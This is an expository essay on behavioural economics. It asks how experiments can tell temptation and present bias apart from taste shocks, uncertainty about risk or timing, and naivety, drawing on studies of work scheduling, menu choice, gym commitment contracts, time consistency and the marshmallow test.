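Large sums could break the second condition, since someone might learn during the week that they are about to run short of cash. The second good also doesn't have to be money. Strack and Taubinsky suggest setting the later date in the work experiment a year away. People would learn almost nothing about that date between making the plan and revising it, so changes in their choices would reflect only the earlier date and their present bias.

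In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants choose, over seven weeks, how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on future dates. Participants received the wages later. When people choose in advance, both the work and the wage are in the future, so beta applies to both and cancels out. When the work is immediate, beta applies only to the wage, so people need a higher wage to do the same amount.

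Suppose that, a week ahead, someone asks for 10 cents to do an extra task. On the day, they ask for 6 cents if they have a free afternoon and 18 cents if they are busy, and the two are equally likely. The average is 12 cents, so beta is 10/12, or 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimate the same figure from their participants, who chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any future date.

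Strack and Taubinsky consider their conditions plausible for this experiment but less so for the earlier one, where both goods were work and people may have been able to learn something about either date. If so, and if the shocks multiply the burden of the work, the true beta could lie anywhere between the lowest and highest individual estimates that researchers would get by ignoring shocks. That range runs from 0.66 to 1.12 even without the most extreme 20% of estimates. Strack and Taubinsky suggest that another reason people seemed more consistent about money than about work is that the value of money may be less subject to shocks.

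Even with prices, mistaken forecasts remain one alternative explanation to temptation. Someone who underestimates how tiresome the tasks will be, or how busy they will be, also asks for more pay on the day than in advance. Strack and Taubinsky count such mistakes as failures of consistent planning, so their test would detect them but would not separate them from present bias. Seven weeks of the same tasks should have taught participants how dull they were, which makes the first mistake less likely, but optimism about free time may last longer.

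Participants also barely anticipated that they would want to do less when the time came. According to the abstract on Rabin's website, they foresaw 9–18% of their own present bias.

### Whether the same people revise each time

If stable differences in present bias explained why some people revise more than others, the same people should revise most on every occasion. Strack and Taubinsky check this in two experiments. In a food-delivery experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), people planned and revised their orders twice. The correlation between rounds in people's tendency to switch to unhealthier food was between 0.2 and 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky square these correlations and conclude that stable differences explain 4–11% of the variation. In the 2015 work experiment, they put the share at no more than 2%. They attribute the rest to taste shocks and other news.

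The figures for food are probably too low. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one round that an observer could predict from the other. But the first round is a noisy measure of a person's stable tendency. If each revision is that tendency plus an independent shock, and the shocks are equally large in both rounds, the share due to the tendency is the correlation itself, or 20–33%. Shocks or careless choices would still account for most of the variation.

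Low stability is also compatible with strong present bias. Suppose everyone had a beta of 0.8 and faced different shocks each week. People would revise towards the immediate option on average, but nobody would do so more reliably than anyone else, so the correlation between rounds would be zero. These correlations are therefore good evidence of large shocks, which make the direction of revisions hard to interpret, but they are little help in estimating how much present bias people have in common.

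Some evidence also points to stable differences between people. In *Working over Time*, people who showed more present bias when dividing the work were more likely to want a binding commitment. But Strack and Taubinsky point out that shocks could still affect the choices of both those who want commitment and those who don't, so separating the two groups doesn't identify anyone's beta.

In most experiments that let people revise an earlier choice, each decision has only some chance of counting, so even a choice about work that starts immediately has an uncertain consequence. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days in advance and again when work was imminent, and included a decision whose consequence was both immediate and certain. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain. A consistent planner who maximises expected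 utility would choose the same way in both cases, because the chance that a decision counts scales the value of every option equally. If the workers faced similar taste shocks in both cases, shocks alone can't explain the difference, though people may also think harder about a choice that is sure to count. The result also suggests that earlier experiments in which immediate choices might not count underestimated present bias.

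## Paying to remove an option from the menu

Temptation gives people a reason to pay to have chocolate taken away. Taste shocks don't, though they can explain why someone plans on fruit and then eats chocolate. Plain preference doesn't either, since a person can ignore food they don't want. An observer who can't separate these explanations by watching what people eat may therefore learn more from how they choose between menus, the sets of options they will have later. With Beth, the observer would ask what she would pay to have D2 closed.

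### The value of keeping an option

Strack and Taubinsky's snack example shows how choices between menus differ from plans. A consistent planner prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 on 80% of days and the healthy one by 5 on the rest, so they plan on the healthy one. If the healthy snack is worth 0, waiting to choose is worth 0.8 on average, because the planner can take whichever snack they prefer on the day. They would therefore pay up to 0.8 to keep the option to switch. A tempted person might make the same plan and the same switch, but would pay to have the unhealthy snack removed from the menu.

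The economist David Kreps modelled this wish for flexibility in 1979. Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, gives a version in which a person doesn't yet know what they will want. For each taste they might turn out to have, they work out how much they would value the best option on the menu, and then they average these values. Adding an option can raise this average or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. A strict preference for a menu with an option removed is therefore inconsistent with every model of this kind, however strongly the possible changes in taste lean one way. Revised plans would be inconsistent with these models only if people reversed a ranking with certainty.

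### Eating the salad and paying for it

A person may want a smaller menu even if they expect to resist temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. In the morning they prefer the vegetarian dish, but a hamburger on the menu will tempt them at lunch. They may give in and eat it, or they may resist and find resisting unpleasant. Either way, they would rather go somewhere that doesn't serve hamburgers.

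Gul and Pesendorfer's main assumption is set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu combining the two is no better than A and no worse than B. They add three standard assumptions:

- The person can rank all menus consistently.
- The ranking has no sudden jumps.
- If the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a lottery between A and some third menu to the same lottery between B and that menu.

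They prove that anyone who meets all four conditions values menus as if by the formula

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)],

where x and y can each be any option on menu A. Here u measures how much the person values an option when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime the person chooses the option with the highest u + v. The value of the menu is the u of that meal minus the cost of self-control, which is the gap in v between the most tempting option and the one they eat.

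Let u be 5 for a salad and 2 for a burger, and let v be 0 for the salad. If v is 2 for the burger, the three possible menus are worth:

- Salad only: 5 + 0 − 0 = 5.
- Burger only: 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.
- Both: the larger of 5 + 0 and 2 + 2, minus 2, which is 3.

The person eats the salad but would pay up to 2 to have the burger removed. If the burger's v is 4 instead, the menu with both is worth the larger of 5 and 6, minus 4, which is 2. The person then eats the burger, because resisting it would subtract 4 and leave them with 1.

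Someone who watched only the lunches would miss this. The values of u + v are 5 and 4 in the first case and 5 and 6 in the second, so the person's meals look exactly like those of someone with ordinary preferences and those utilities. The meal choices never violate the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. The choice of restaurant shows how much of the burger's appeal the person would rather be without.

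The amount a person would pay to remove the burger poorly predicts whether they would eat it. With these utilities, that amount equals the burger's v, up to 3. If the burger stays on the menu, someone with a v of 2.9 always eats the salad and someone with a v of 4 always eats the burger, yet they would pay 2.9 and 3 to remove it.

Lotteries can put these amounts on a common scale. In the first case, facing both dishes is exactly as good as a draw that gives a salad-only menu with probability 1/3 and a burger-only menu with probability 2/3, since 5/3 + 4/3 = 3. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if the person sometimes resists, enough choices of this kind determine both u and v, apart from the zero point of each and a unit that they share. If the person never resists, u and v have separate units, so the strength of the temptation can't be compared with the value of the meal.

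### The same person without self-control

In Strotz's model, temptation changes what people choose, but resisting it doesn't make them worse off. The later self picks the option with the highest v, and the earlier self judges that choice by u. With both dishes on the menu, the later self eats the burger whether its v is 2 or 4, and the menu is worth 2. If the burger's v were below 0, the later self would eat the salad and the menu would be worth 5. If the person knows how strong the temptation will be, the menu can't be worth 3. A Strotz planner therefore pays for commitment only if they expect to give in.

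Gul and Pesendorfer obtain Strotz's model as the limit of their own when self-control becomes so hard that the person never uses it. The two models then predict the same behaviour, so choices can't show which is right, but they support different judgements about welfare. In Strotz's model, the morning self and the lunchtime self disagree, and removing the burger helps the first but harms the second. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person's preferences don't change during the day, and removing the burger makes the person better off.

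Set betweenness also rules out some familiar kinds of temptation. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that some of these are plausible and may matter in applications. For example, a plate of biscuits and a bowl of crisps may each be easy to resist alone but tiring to resist together, which would make the combined menu worse than either. The axiom also rules out valuing flexibility. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2013) extends the model to people who expect temptation but are unsure what would be best for them. Such a person might pay to remove the burger and to keep both salad and soup.

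### Temptation that varies from day to day

A value of 3 for the menu with both dishes doesn't fit Strotz's model, which allows only 5 or 2. Someone might value the menu at 3 because self-control is costly, or because they give in on some days and not on others. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, prove that random temptation can reproduce the whole menu ranking of Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

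In their construction, the later self chooses the option with the highest v + A × u, where A is a random number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When A is low, temptation is strong. With a v of 2 for the burger, the later self compares 5 × A for the salad with 2 + 2 × A for the burger, and eats the salad only if A is above 2/3. The later self therefore eats the salad one time in three and the burger two times in three, so the menu is worth 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 2, which is 3 again.

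The match holds for any menu. As A rises slightly, the highest available value of v + A × u rises at a rate equal to the u of the option the later self is choosing. Adding up these increases from A = 0 to A = 1 gives the average u of the person's choices. This total is also the highest value at A = 1 minus the highest value at A = 0, or max(u + v) − max(v), which is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.

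The next table compares these accounts with plain preference and with uncertain tastes. In the last row, the salad is worth 8 and the burger 0 on half the days, and on the other half the salad is worth 2 and the burger 4.

| Account | Salad only | Both | Burger only | How often they eat the burger if both are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain preference | 5 | 5 | 2 | Never |
| Costly self-control (v = 2) | 5 | 3 | 2 | Never |
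| Costly self-control (v = 4) | 5 | 2 | 2 | Always |
| Strotz, known temptation | 5 | 2 | 2 | Always |
| Random temptation | 5 | 3 | 2 | Two times in three |
| Uncertain tastes | 5 | 6 | 2 | Half the time |

An observer who sees both menu choices and meals can tell the first, second and fifth rows apart. Menu choices alone don't distinguish the second from the fifth, and meals alone don't distinguish the first from the second. Dekel and Lipman prove that if a costly self-control model and a random temptation model predict the same meals and agree about which meal is better, the person with self-control costs always wants commitment more. In the example, eating the burger leaves the person 3 worse off. Someone who eats it two times in three loses 2 on average, which fully explains why they would pay 2 to remove it from the menu. If they would pay 2 but never eat the burger, the 2 must be the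 cost of resisting it.

This reasoning assumes that people forecast their own choices correctly. Someone who wrongly fears giving in two times in three would also pay 2 and never eat the burger. To rule this out, the observer has to ask people what they expect to choose and also see what they do choose from the menus they wanted to avoid. Observers rarely see those choices outside a laboratory, because people who want commitment usually get it.

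### A tempting story during a dull task

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, designed an experiment to collect all of this evidence. Each of 120 people wrote about a strange event in their life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. Participants then had to spend 45 minutes watching a number that changed every second and enter it whenever a prompt appeared. Each of the five prompts paid $2 for a correct answer, but anyone who read the story during the task was paid for only four prompts.

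Before the task, people ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and a choice during the task. Half the time, Toussaert gave people the choice regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, they were more likely to get a menu they had ranked higher, so they had a reason to rank honestly. She also asked how much money they would give up, or how many extra minutes they would work, to get a higher-ranked menu. In the last column, two menus count as equal if a person would give up no money and do no extra work to get one instead of the other, and as different otherwise.

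| Ranking | What it suggests | First ranking | Taking payments into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story, then choice, then story | Tempted, expects to resist | 36% | 23% |
| No story first, choice and story equal | Tempted, expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Choice first | Wants flexibility | 34% | About 17% |
| No story and choice equal, then story | Not tempted | 9% | 30% |
| No story, then story, then choice | Dislikes having the choice | 7% | 8% |

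People who ranked the menus at random would have produced the first ranking about 8% of the time. Strotz's model with known temptation predicts the second ranking, which was very rare. Set betweenness did not do especially well either. It rules out ranking the menu with both options first or last, but about 41% of people did so. The figure was still about a quarter after taking payments into account.

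Of the 43 people whose first ranking suggested effortful self-control, 42 guessed that someone with the same ranking would not read the story. Twenty-seven of them had to choose whether to read it, and only one did, compared with a quarter of everyone else who had the choice.

This seems to count against random temptation, though how strongly depends on the prices. On average, the 43 would pay 14 cents to avoid the choice, and another 31 cents to have the choice instead of certain access. If they would pay the 14 cents only because they feared giving in, they must have expected to give in with probability 14/45, or about 31%, and about eight of the 27 should have read the story. However, the prices on offer stopped at 50 cents, while losing one prompt cost about $1.57 on average, given how often people answered correctly. If avoiding certain access was worth that much to them, a 9% chance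 of giving in explains the 14 cents. Two or three of the 27 would then typically read the story, and one would be unsurprising. A guess about whether someone will read the story is also too coarse to detect a 9% chance.

Toussaert has more direct evidence that having the choice made the task harder. Among people without access to the story, 52% answered every prompt correctly, compared with 32% of those who could choose to read it. Adjusting for people's rankings and payments leaves a gap of about 19 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. On most of Toussaert's measures, the gap was concentrated among people whose earlier plans or preferences conflicted with reading the story. The people most curious about the story were also willing to pay more to avoid the choice. Both patterns fit temptation better than a general dislike of decisions, but the sample is too small to measure the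 effect precisely.

If resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, counting how often people give in understates how much temptation harms them. Toussaert gives the example of a ban on smoking in public places, which could help former smokers who never relapse by making it less tiring to abstain.

Tedious work alone doesn't make people want fewer options. Dean describes a 2015 experiment, run with McNeill, in which 124 people chose between contracts for doing sums. One paid 20 cents for at least 20 sums, another paid 40 cents for at least 50, and a flexible contract offered both. About 35% of people preferred flexibility, and only 6% preferred commitment. People who valued the extra option also used it more often.

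### Contracts to visit the gym more, and less

A strict preference for a smaller menu would rule out plain preference if people always chose what they ranked highest. But with softmax noise, some people will choose a commitment they don't want. If a contract is worth 1 less to someone than having no contract and alpha is 1, they still take it 27% of the time.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested whether such mistakes matter in a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people. As Dean describes it, people could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym more than a set number of times in the next month. The conditional offer paid no more, so its only attraction was as a commitment. Between 32% and 64% of people took it, depending on whether the target was 8, 12 or 16 visits.

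The researchers also offered contracts that paid $80 only if the member went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Few gym members need help to stay away, yet between 27% and 34% took these contracts. People who took a contract to go more often were also more likely to take one to go less often. If they had taken the first because they wanted to exercise more, they should have been especially unwilling to accept a penalty for exercising. The least popular contract for more visits was about as popular as the contracts for fewer visits, so its take-up alone is hardly evidence of temptation.

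Social pressure could explain some of these choices, depending on the kind. People who want to seem keen on exercise would take contracts to go more and refuse contracts to go less, while people who feel they should accept whatever a researcher offers would take both. The second kind of pressure could explain why some people took both, but so could careless answers. Some choices may also carry little financial risk. Someone who is sure of going only three times can accept a contract to go fewer than 16 times without risking the $80.

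An observer could correct for noise by subtracting the take-up of contracts for fewer visits from the take-up of contracts for more visits, but noise is not the only problem. Carrera and colleagues found little association between taking a contract and either actual or perceived time inconsistency, so the people who wanted contracts to go more were not clearly the ones with a self-control problem. In *Working over Time*, by contrast, Dean reports an estimated beta of 0.84 for people who wanted commitment and 0.97 for those who didn't.

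Carrera and colleagues also gave some people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency. This reduced demand for the contracts, although in theory people who are aware of their inconsistency are the ones who want them. One possible reason is that people learned they would probably miss the target and lose the $80. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off on average, even though it increased exercise. A 2024 reproduction of the study confirmed its main results.

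A yes-or-no offer can also overstate demand for commitment, because if nobody wants it, the only possible mistake is to say yes. The same problem affects contracts to quit smoking, limits on phone apps and offers of a voucher for personal data. Asking people to name a price is better because some will go too high and others too low, and these errors can cancel out.

Carrera and colleagues therefore also asked what people would pay for an incentive that gave them money for each gym visit. Suppose someone expects to go 8 times without the incentive and 9 times with a payment of $1 per visit. If they are time-consistent, the incentive is worth between $8 and $9 to them. They collect $8 for visits they would have made anyway, and the ninth visit can't add more than the extra dollar, or they would have made it without being paid. Someone who values the incentive at $12 must have another reason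 to want that ninth visit. One such reason is present bias, where the person wants to go more often than they expect to choose at the time. People in the experiment valued the incentive at more than time consistency allows, so there is still evidence of some wish to commit, even though the contracts were a poor measure of it.

Dean lists studies in which people could remove some of their own options. Average take-up was 45%, but it ranged from under 10% to 93% across studies. Toussaert notes that 59% of people in *Working over Time* wanted commitment when it was free, but almost none did when it cost 25 cents.

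### People who see no need for commitment

Noise makes some people look tempted when they aren't, while naivety hides temptation. An observer who identifies temptation by the demand for commitment will miss naive people, who see no need for it. They may be the people temptation harms most, since they take no precautions.

Gym members' forecasts can differ greatly from their behaviour. Dean describes a study by DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) of 7,978 gym members. Customers expected to go 9.5 times a month and went 4.5 times. Among those with monthly contracts, 80% would have saved money by paying for each visit, because they were paying about $17 a visit when they could have paid $10. These forecasts don't fit a sophisticated person, who might buy a monthly contract to make each extra visit free but wouldn't expect to go twice as often as they did.

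Partially naive people do sometimes buy commitment, but it may be too weak to work. Suppose making a deposit in a savings account costs 10 now and brings a benefit of 12 later. The person's beta is 0.5, but they think it is 0.75. They expect the benefit to feel like only 9 when they have to make the deposit, so they foresee that they won't save. They therefore agree to a later penalty of 2 for missing the deposit, expecting the benefit and the avoided penalty together to feel like 0.75 × 14, or 10.5, which is more than the cost. In fact they feel like only 7, so the person doesn't save and pays the penalty. A sophisticated person with the same beta would know that the penalty has to be above 8.

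*When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which low-income savers chose their own savings plans and the penalties for breaking them. The accounts greatly increased bank savings on average, but 55% of clients broke their plans and lost money. One possible explanation is that the penalties were too low. Dean adds that most people who defaulted did so almost immediately, which makes unexpected expenses a less likely cause. Wanting commitment was good evidence that these people expected temptation, but an observer who judged the strength of that temptation by the penalties they chose would have underestimated it.

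### People who explain their own behaviour wrongly

One way to find naive people is to compare what they expected to do with what they did. Le Yaouanq develops a version of this idea for people who first choose a menu and later choose from it. But Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, argue that people can learn to predict their own behaviour without learning what causes it.

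In this model, a person remembers what they did but not how appealing it seemed. They also hold a fixed, overly flattering belief about their motives. When they do something they didn't expect, they change their beliefs about something other than their motives. For example, a smoker who smokes more than planned may conclude that smoking helps them concentrate.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows the consequences. A student has a beta of 0.5 but believes it is 1. The number of parties he attends each month equals the fun he expects minus beta times the later harm of 8. The fun he expects is halfway between his general belief about parties and his impression of this month's invitations. Both start at an average of 10.

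He predicts that he will go to 10 − 8, or 2, parties. He actually goes to 10 − 0.5 × 8, or 6. Since he is sure that he gives the later harm its full weight, he decides that parties must be more fun than he thought, which makes him go to more of them. His general belief keeps rising until it settles at 18. He then expects fun of 14, halfway between 18 and 10, and goes to 14 − 4, or 10, parties. This matches his prediction of 18 − 8, so his behaviour no longer surprises him.

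Heidhues and colleagues call this apparent sophistication. The student forecasts his behaviour perfectly and wants no commitment, because he thinks 10 parties is the right number. An observer who checks his forecasts and offers to limit his invitations will conclude that he simply loves parties. A truly sophisticated student, with the same beta but accurate beliefs, would go to 6, so the false belief also makes the problem worse.

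The student's mistake shows when the later consequences change. If the harm rises from 8 to 12, perhaps because exams are coming, he predicts that he will cut back from 10 parties to 6, but he goes to 14 − 0.5 × 12 = 8. Someone who really gave the future full weight would cut back as much as they predicted. A new setting can also expose the mistake, because a belief about parties doesn't help him predict how he will behave on a diet.

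Heidhues and colleagues think this may explain the behaviour of experienced payday-loan borrowers in a 2022 study by Allcott and colleagues. Like the student, these borrowers mispredicted how they would respond to a change in incentives, even though long practice might seem to have taught them about their present bias. Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested explicitly for apparent sophistication.

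## Giving up on a delayed reward

In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or have two when an adult comes back. Many children choose to wait but eat the first marshmallow a few minutes later. They seem to have given in to temptation, like Alice at the donut shop, but they also don't know how long the adult will be or whether the second marshmallow will arrive. An employee who stops waiting for a promised promotion may be in the same position.

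### A hyperbolic curve without temptation

The idea that an unknown risk can look like impatience goes back to the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou, who formalised it in 1998. If the risk of losing a reward is known and constant at λ per day, the reward is still available after t days with probability e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting.

A person who doesn't know λ has to average over the rates it might have. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the case in which the prior over rates is exponential with mean k:

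f(λ) = (1/k) × e^(−λ/k).

Low rates are the most likely under this prior, but high ones are possible. The probability that the reward survives t days is then

∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. This is exactly the hyperbolic discounting formula, with k now standing for the average risk.

The curve flattens because risky promises fail early. Suppose half of all promises have a 50% chance of failing each day and the other half have a 1% chance. A promise of unknown type loses about 25% of its value over the first day. By day ten, nearly all the promises that haven't failed are the safe type, so one more day reduces their value by only about 1%.

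People's guesses about risk seem to have this shape. Takahashi and colleagues tested Sozou's account in *A Hyperbolic Decay of Subjective Probability of Obtaining Delayed Rewards*. Story and colleagues report that the probability people gave to receiving a delayed reward fell hyperbolically with the delay, and that people whose guesses fell faster also discounted more steeply. But the causation could run the other way, if impatient people justify their choices by doubting that the reward will come.

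Lost time can produce the same curve. Even an "immediate" reward takes some time m to collect, and someone who wants the most reward per hour divides each reward by the total time it takes. A reward that comes d later then has a weight of m/(m + d) relative to an immediate one, which is 1/(1 + kd) with k = 1/m. Story and colleagues give the example of a lawyer paid by the hour who buys a quick sandwich on weekdays but might queue for a better lunch at the weekend.

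### What a surviving promise teaches

When choosing in advance between $100 and $110 a day later, a tempted person and a cautious one make the same choice if k = 1, but they would behave differently once time passes.

On day 30, the tempted person takes the $100, but the cautious person now thinks the promise is safer. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by e^(−30λ), giving another exponential distribution with mean k/(1 + 30k), or 1/31. The payment therefore has a 31/32 chance of surviving one more day, so tomorrow's $110 is worth about $107.

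| | Today: $100 now or $110 tomorrow | Today: the same payments 30 days later | On day 30: $100 now or $110 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | $100 (100 against 55) | $110 (3.4 against 3.2) | $100 (100 against 55) |
| Cautious | $100 (100 against 55) | $110 (3.4 against 3.2) | $110 (107 against 100) |

The first two columns are identical, so a static reversal can't distinguish temptation from caution. The dynamic reversal in the last column does distinguish them, at least if they are the only two possible explanations. The cautious person keeps to the plan for any pair of dates, because surviving s days multiplies the value of both payments by 1 + ks and leaves their order unchanged.

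In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) point out that economists use "hyperbolic discounting" for both kinds of reversal, although Sozou's model produces only the static one. Their example is a person who decides in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April rather than eight hours on 15 April. They say that as April approaches and the tax laws remain in force, this person should be "even more resolved" to do it on the earlier date. That is slightly too strong, since the person preferred the earlier date all along. In the example with money, the ratio of the two values stays at 1.07, but the gap between them grows from about 20 cents to more than $6, so a person with softmax noise would become less likely to break the plan by mistake.

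All this assumes that the person finds out whether the promise still stands. It also suggests asking whether the person wants flexibility or commitment. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) uses this contrast to study choices about personal data.

### Students asked the same question twice

The Amsterdam snack study compared plans with later choices, but didn't collect advance choices for both a near date and a far one. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) collected all the choices needed to compare static and dynamic reversals in the same people. The participants were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia who met every week for tutorials, so waiting for a payment meant no extra trip.

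Students chose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. On the first day they did this twice, once with the $100 available immediately and once with it four weeks away. Four weeks later they chose again between $100 immediately and a larger amount the next week. Each list shows the smallest later payment a student would wait for, and Halevy uses the three amounts to test three properties:

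- Stationarity: on the first day, the student asks for the same amount to wait a week now as to wait a week in the future. A static reversal breaks this.
- Time consistency: the student asks for the same amount to wait from week four to week five whether the question comes in advance or in week four. A dynamic reversal breaks this.
- Time invariance: the student asks for the same amount to wait a week from "now", whichever week "now" is.

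Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A static reversal therefore guarantees a dynamic one only if the person's tastes don't change with the calendar, which most studies had assumed. A failure of stationarity also isn't a fault in itself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Time Consistency and Stationarity*, finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

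Halevy ran a main experiment with 117 usable participants and a second version with 59, in which the gap was five weeks.

| Stationary on the first day? | Kept to the plan? | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 35% | 37% |
| No | Yes | 13% | 5% |
| Yes | No | 21% | 20% |
| No | No | 31% | 37% |

Sozou's account predicts the pattern in the second row, although about half of these students were less patient about the distant week. Halevy suggests they may have expected to miss tutorials near the end of term.

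A tempted person with fixed tastes belongs in the last row and should also ask for the same amount from "now" on both occasions. Only 3 of the 117 students, and 5 of the 59, met both conditions and differed in the direction of present bias. The count is low partly because the test is demanding. A present-biased student who was also shorter of cash in week four than in week one would fail it, and so would one whose answer was off by a dollar through carelessness. Carelessness can also make students who kept to their plans look inconsistent. If differences of a dollar don't count, the share who kept to their plans rises from 48% to 60% in the main experiment and from 42% to 56% in the second version.

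Static choices were a poor guide to who would change plans. Nearly half of the students who became less patient when the day came had shown no static reversal (18 of 37 in the main experiment and 10 of 22 in the second version), so a one-day experiment would have missed them. Among students with static present bias, 8 of 22 kept exactly to their plans in the main experiment, but only 1 of 15 did in the second version. These samples are too small to say how often a static reversal leads to a broken plan.

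Money also makes the broken plans hard to interpret. On average, students asked for $103.68 to wait a week at the start and $104.92 four weeks later, which suggests something in their lives had changed. In the main experiment, 25 students refused every later payment on at least one of the two occasions when they could have $100 immediately. Only 4 of them made the same choices both times, and 18 were among the 37 students who became less patient. Halevy thinks many were short of cash. A steady weakness for immediate money should have appeared on both occasions, so a good explanation for this group is a cash shortage, which is a taste shock rather than temptation.

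### When waiting is bad news

The students knew when each payment would come. When the wait is known, neither caution nor hyperbolic discounting explains why a child would start waiting and then stop. Suppose the adult will return in exactly 15 minutes and a child values two marshmallows twice as much as one. At the start, the two are worth 2/(1 + 15k). If that is more than 1, the value of one marshmallow now, the child waits. After ten minutes the two are worth 2/(1 + 5k), which is even more, so a child who was willing to start has more reason to continue as time passes. For the child to stop, temptation has to fluctuate or resisting it has to become tiring.

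McGuire and Kable argued in 2013 that an unknown wait is different because the time people have already waited is evidence about the time that remains. Someone who has sat through two hours of a film knows that the end must be near, but someone who has been on hold for an hour may reasonably conclude that nobody is going to answer. McGuire and Kable found that in several everyday situations, the longer people had already waited, the longer they predicted the remaining wait would be. In those situations, it is sensible to wait for a while and then give up.

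Sozou's mathematics can show when to stop. Suppose the child thinks the adult returns at some constant but unknown rate, with an exponential prior of mean k per minute. After t minutes with no adult, the expected rate has fallen to k/(1 + kt). This is the same update as before, but now it lowers the chance of getting the reward instead of the chance of losing it. Let the second marshmallow be worth 1 and each minute of waiting cost 0.1. The child should wait as long as k/(1 + kt) is above 0.1:

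| Expected rate of return at the start (k) | When to give up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 per minute | After 8 minutes |
| 0.2 per minute | After 5 minutes |
| 0.1 per minute or less | At once |

A child with k = 0.5 chooses to wait, holds out for eight minutes, then eats the marshmallow. The child has followed the best plan from the beginning, although an observer would see a dynamic reversal.

People adjust how long they wait to the delays they encounter. In an earlier experiment by McGuire and Kable, participants waited for rewards that came after varying delays and could quit at any time. Some faced delays that made it worthwhile to keep waiting. Others, for whom a reward that hadn't come quickly was likely to take very long, gave up sooner.

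One way to separate such a plan from temptation is to ask in advance how long the person means to wait. A cautious child might say "a few minutes", while a naive tempted child would expect to last until the end. A clock showing the time left should also keep the cautious child waiting, but it would do less for a child who can't stop looking at the marshmallow.

### Birds that switch bushes

Dasgupta and Maskin use uncertain timing to explain why people and animals abandon larger rewards for smaller ones. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more and will probably ripen later, but either crop may ripen early. Crows may come and eat everything at any time.

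Here is a version with invented numbers. The raspberries hold 100 calories and will probably ripen in 10 hours, while the blackberries hold 200 and will probably ripen in 20. In each hour before then, either crop has a 2% chance, as judged at the start, of ripening early. Crows arrive at a rate of 10% an hour. At the start, the raspberries are worth 42 calories on average and the blackberries 51, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has happened just before the tenth hour, the raspberries are worth almost 100 and the blackberries only 87, so the bird does best to change bushes. The raspberries become the better choice shortly before the sixth hour.

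The bird switches to the raspberries because it had preferred the blackberries partly for the chance that they would ripen early. Each hour in which neither crop ripens reduces the chance of early ripening, and the loss is greater for the blackberries because they are the larger crop. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, under these assumptions, the bird can switch only in this direction. They extend the result to other patterns of uncertainty, though not to all. For instance, if only the raspberries could ripen early during some period, waiting without seeing them ripen would make them less attractive.

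So caution about timing can produce the dynamic reversal that caution about survival can't. But the blackbird has no reason to stop itself from switching, and pigeons in the laboratory sometimes do stop themselves. In experiments from the 1970s by Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie, pigeons pecked one key for a small amount of food soon or another for a larger amount later, and could change their choice before the small amount arrived. A third key removed the chance to change. Few pigeons used it much at first, and most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched to the smaller amount.

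Dasgupta and Maskin explain this by supposing that evolution gave pigeons an urge to switch that helps them in typical situations. In the laboratory, food never comes early, so the pigeon gets less food when it follows the urge, and after many rounds it learns to peck the third key. If they are right, temptation and caution are both part of the explanation, since the urge that tempts the pigeon evolved as a sensible response to uncertainty. Their theory fits the experiments, but they already knew the results when they built it. As a stricter test, they suggest examining whether the choices each species usually faces predict how much it switches.

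### Reliable and unreliable adults

In 2013, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin tested whether trust in an adult affects how long children wait, using 28 children aged three to five. Before the marshmallow test, an adult twice promised each child better materials for an art project. The adult brought the materials to half the children and returned to the other half with only an apology.

The children then had up to 15 minutes alone with a marshmallow. Those with the reliable adult waited about 12 minutes on average, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full time. Those with the unreliable adult waited about 3 minutes, and only 1 of 14 lasted.

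This effect is very large for such a brief experience, and hard to explain by differences in willpower, because the researchers decided which children met which adult. But two disappointments might also leave a child upset and in need of a treat, which would be a taste shock. A later study by Michaelson and Munakata makes this less likely, because preschoolers who only watched an adult treat someone else badly were still less willing to wait for that adult. Neither study shows that caution is the only reason children stop waiting, and five of the 14 children with the reliable adult also ate the marshmallow early.

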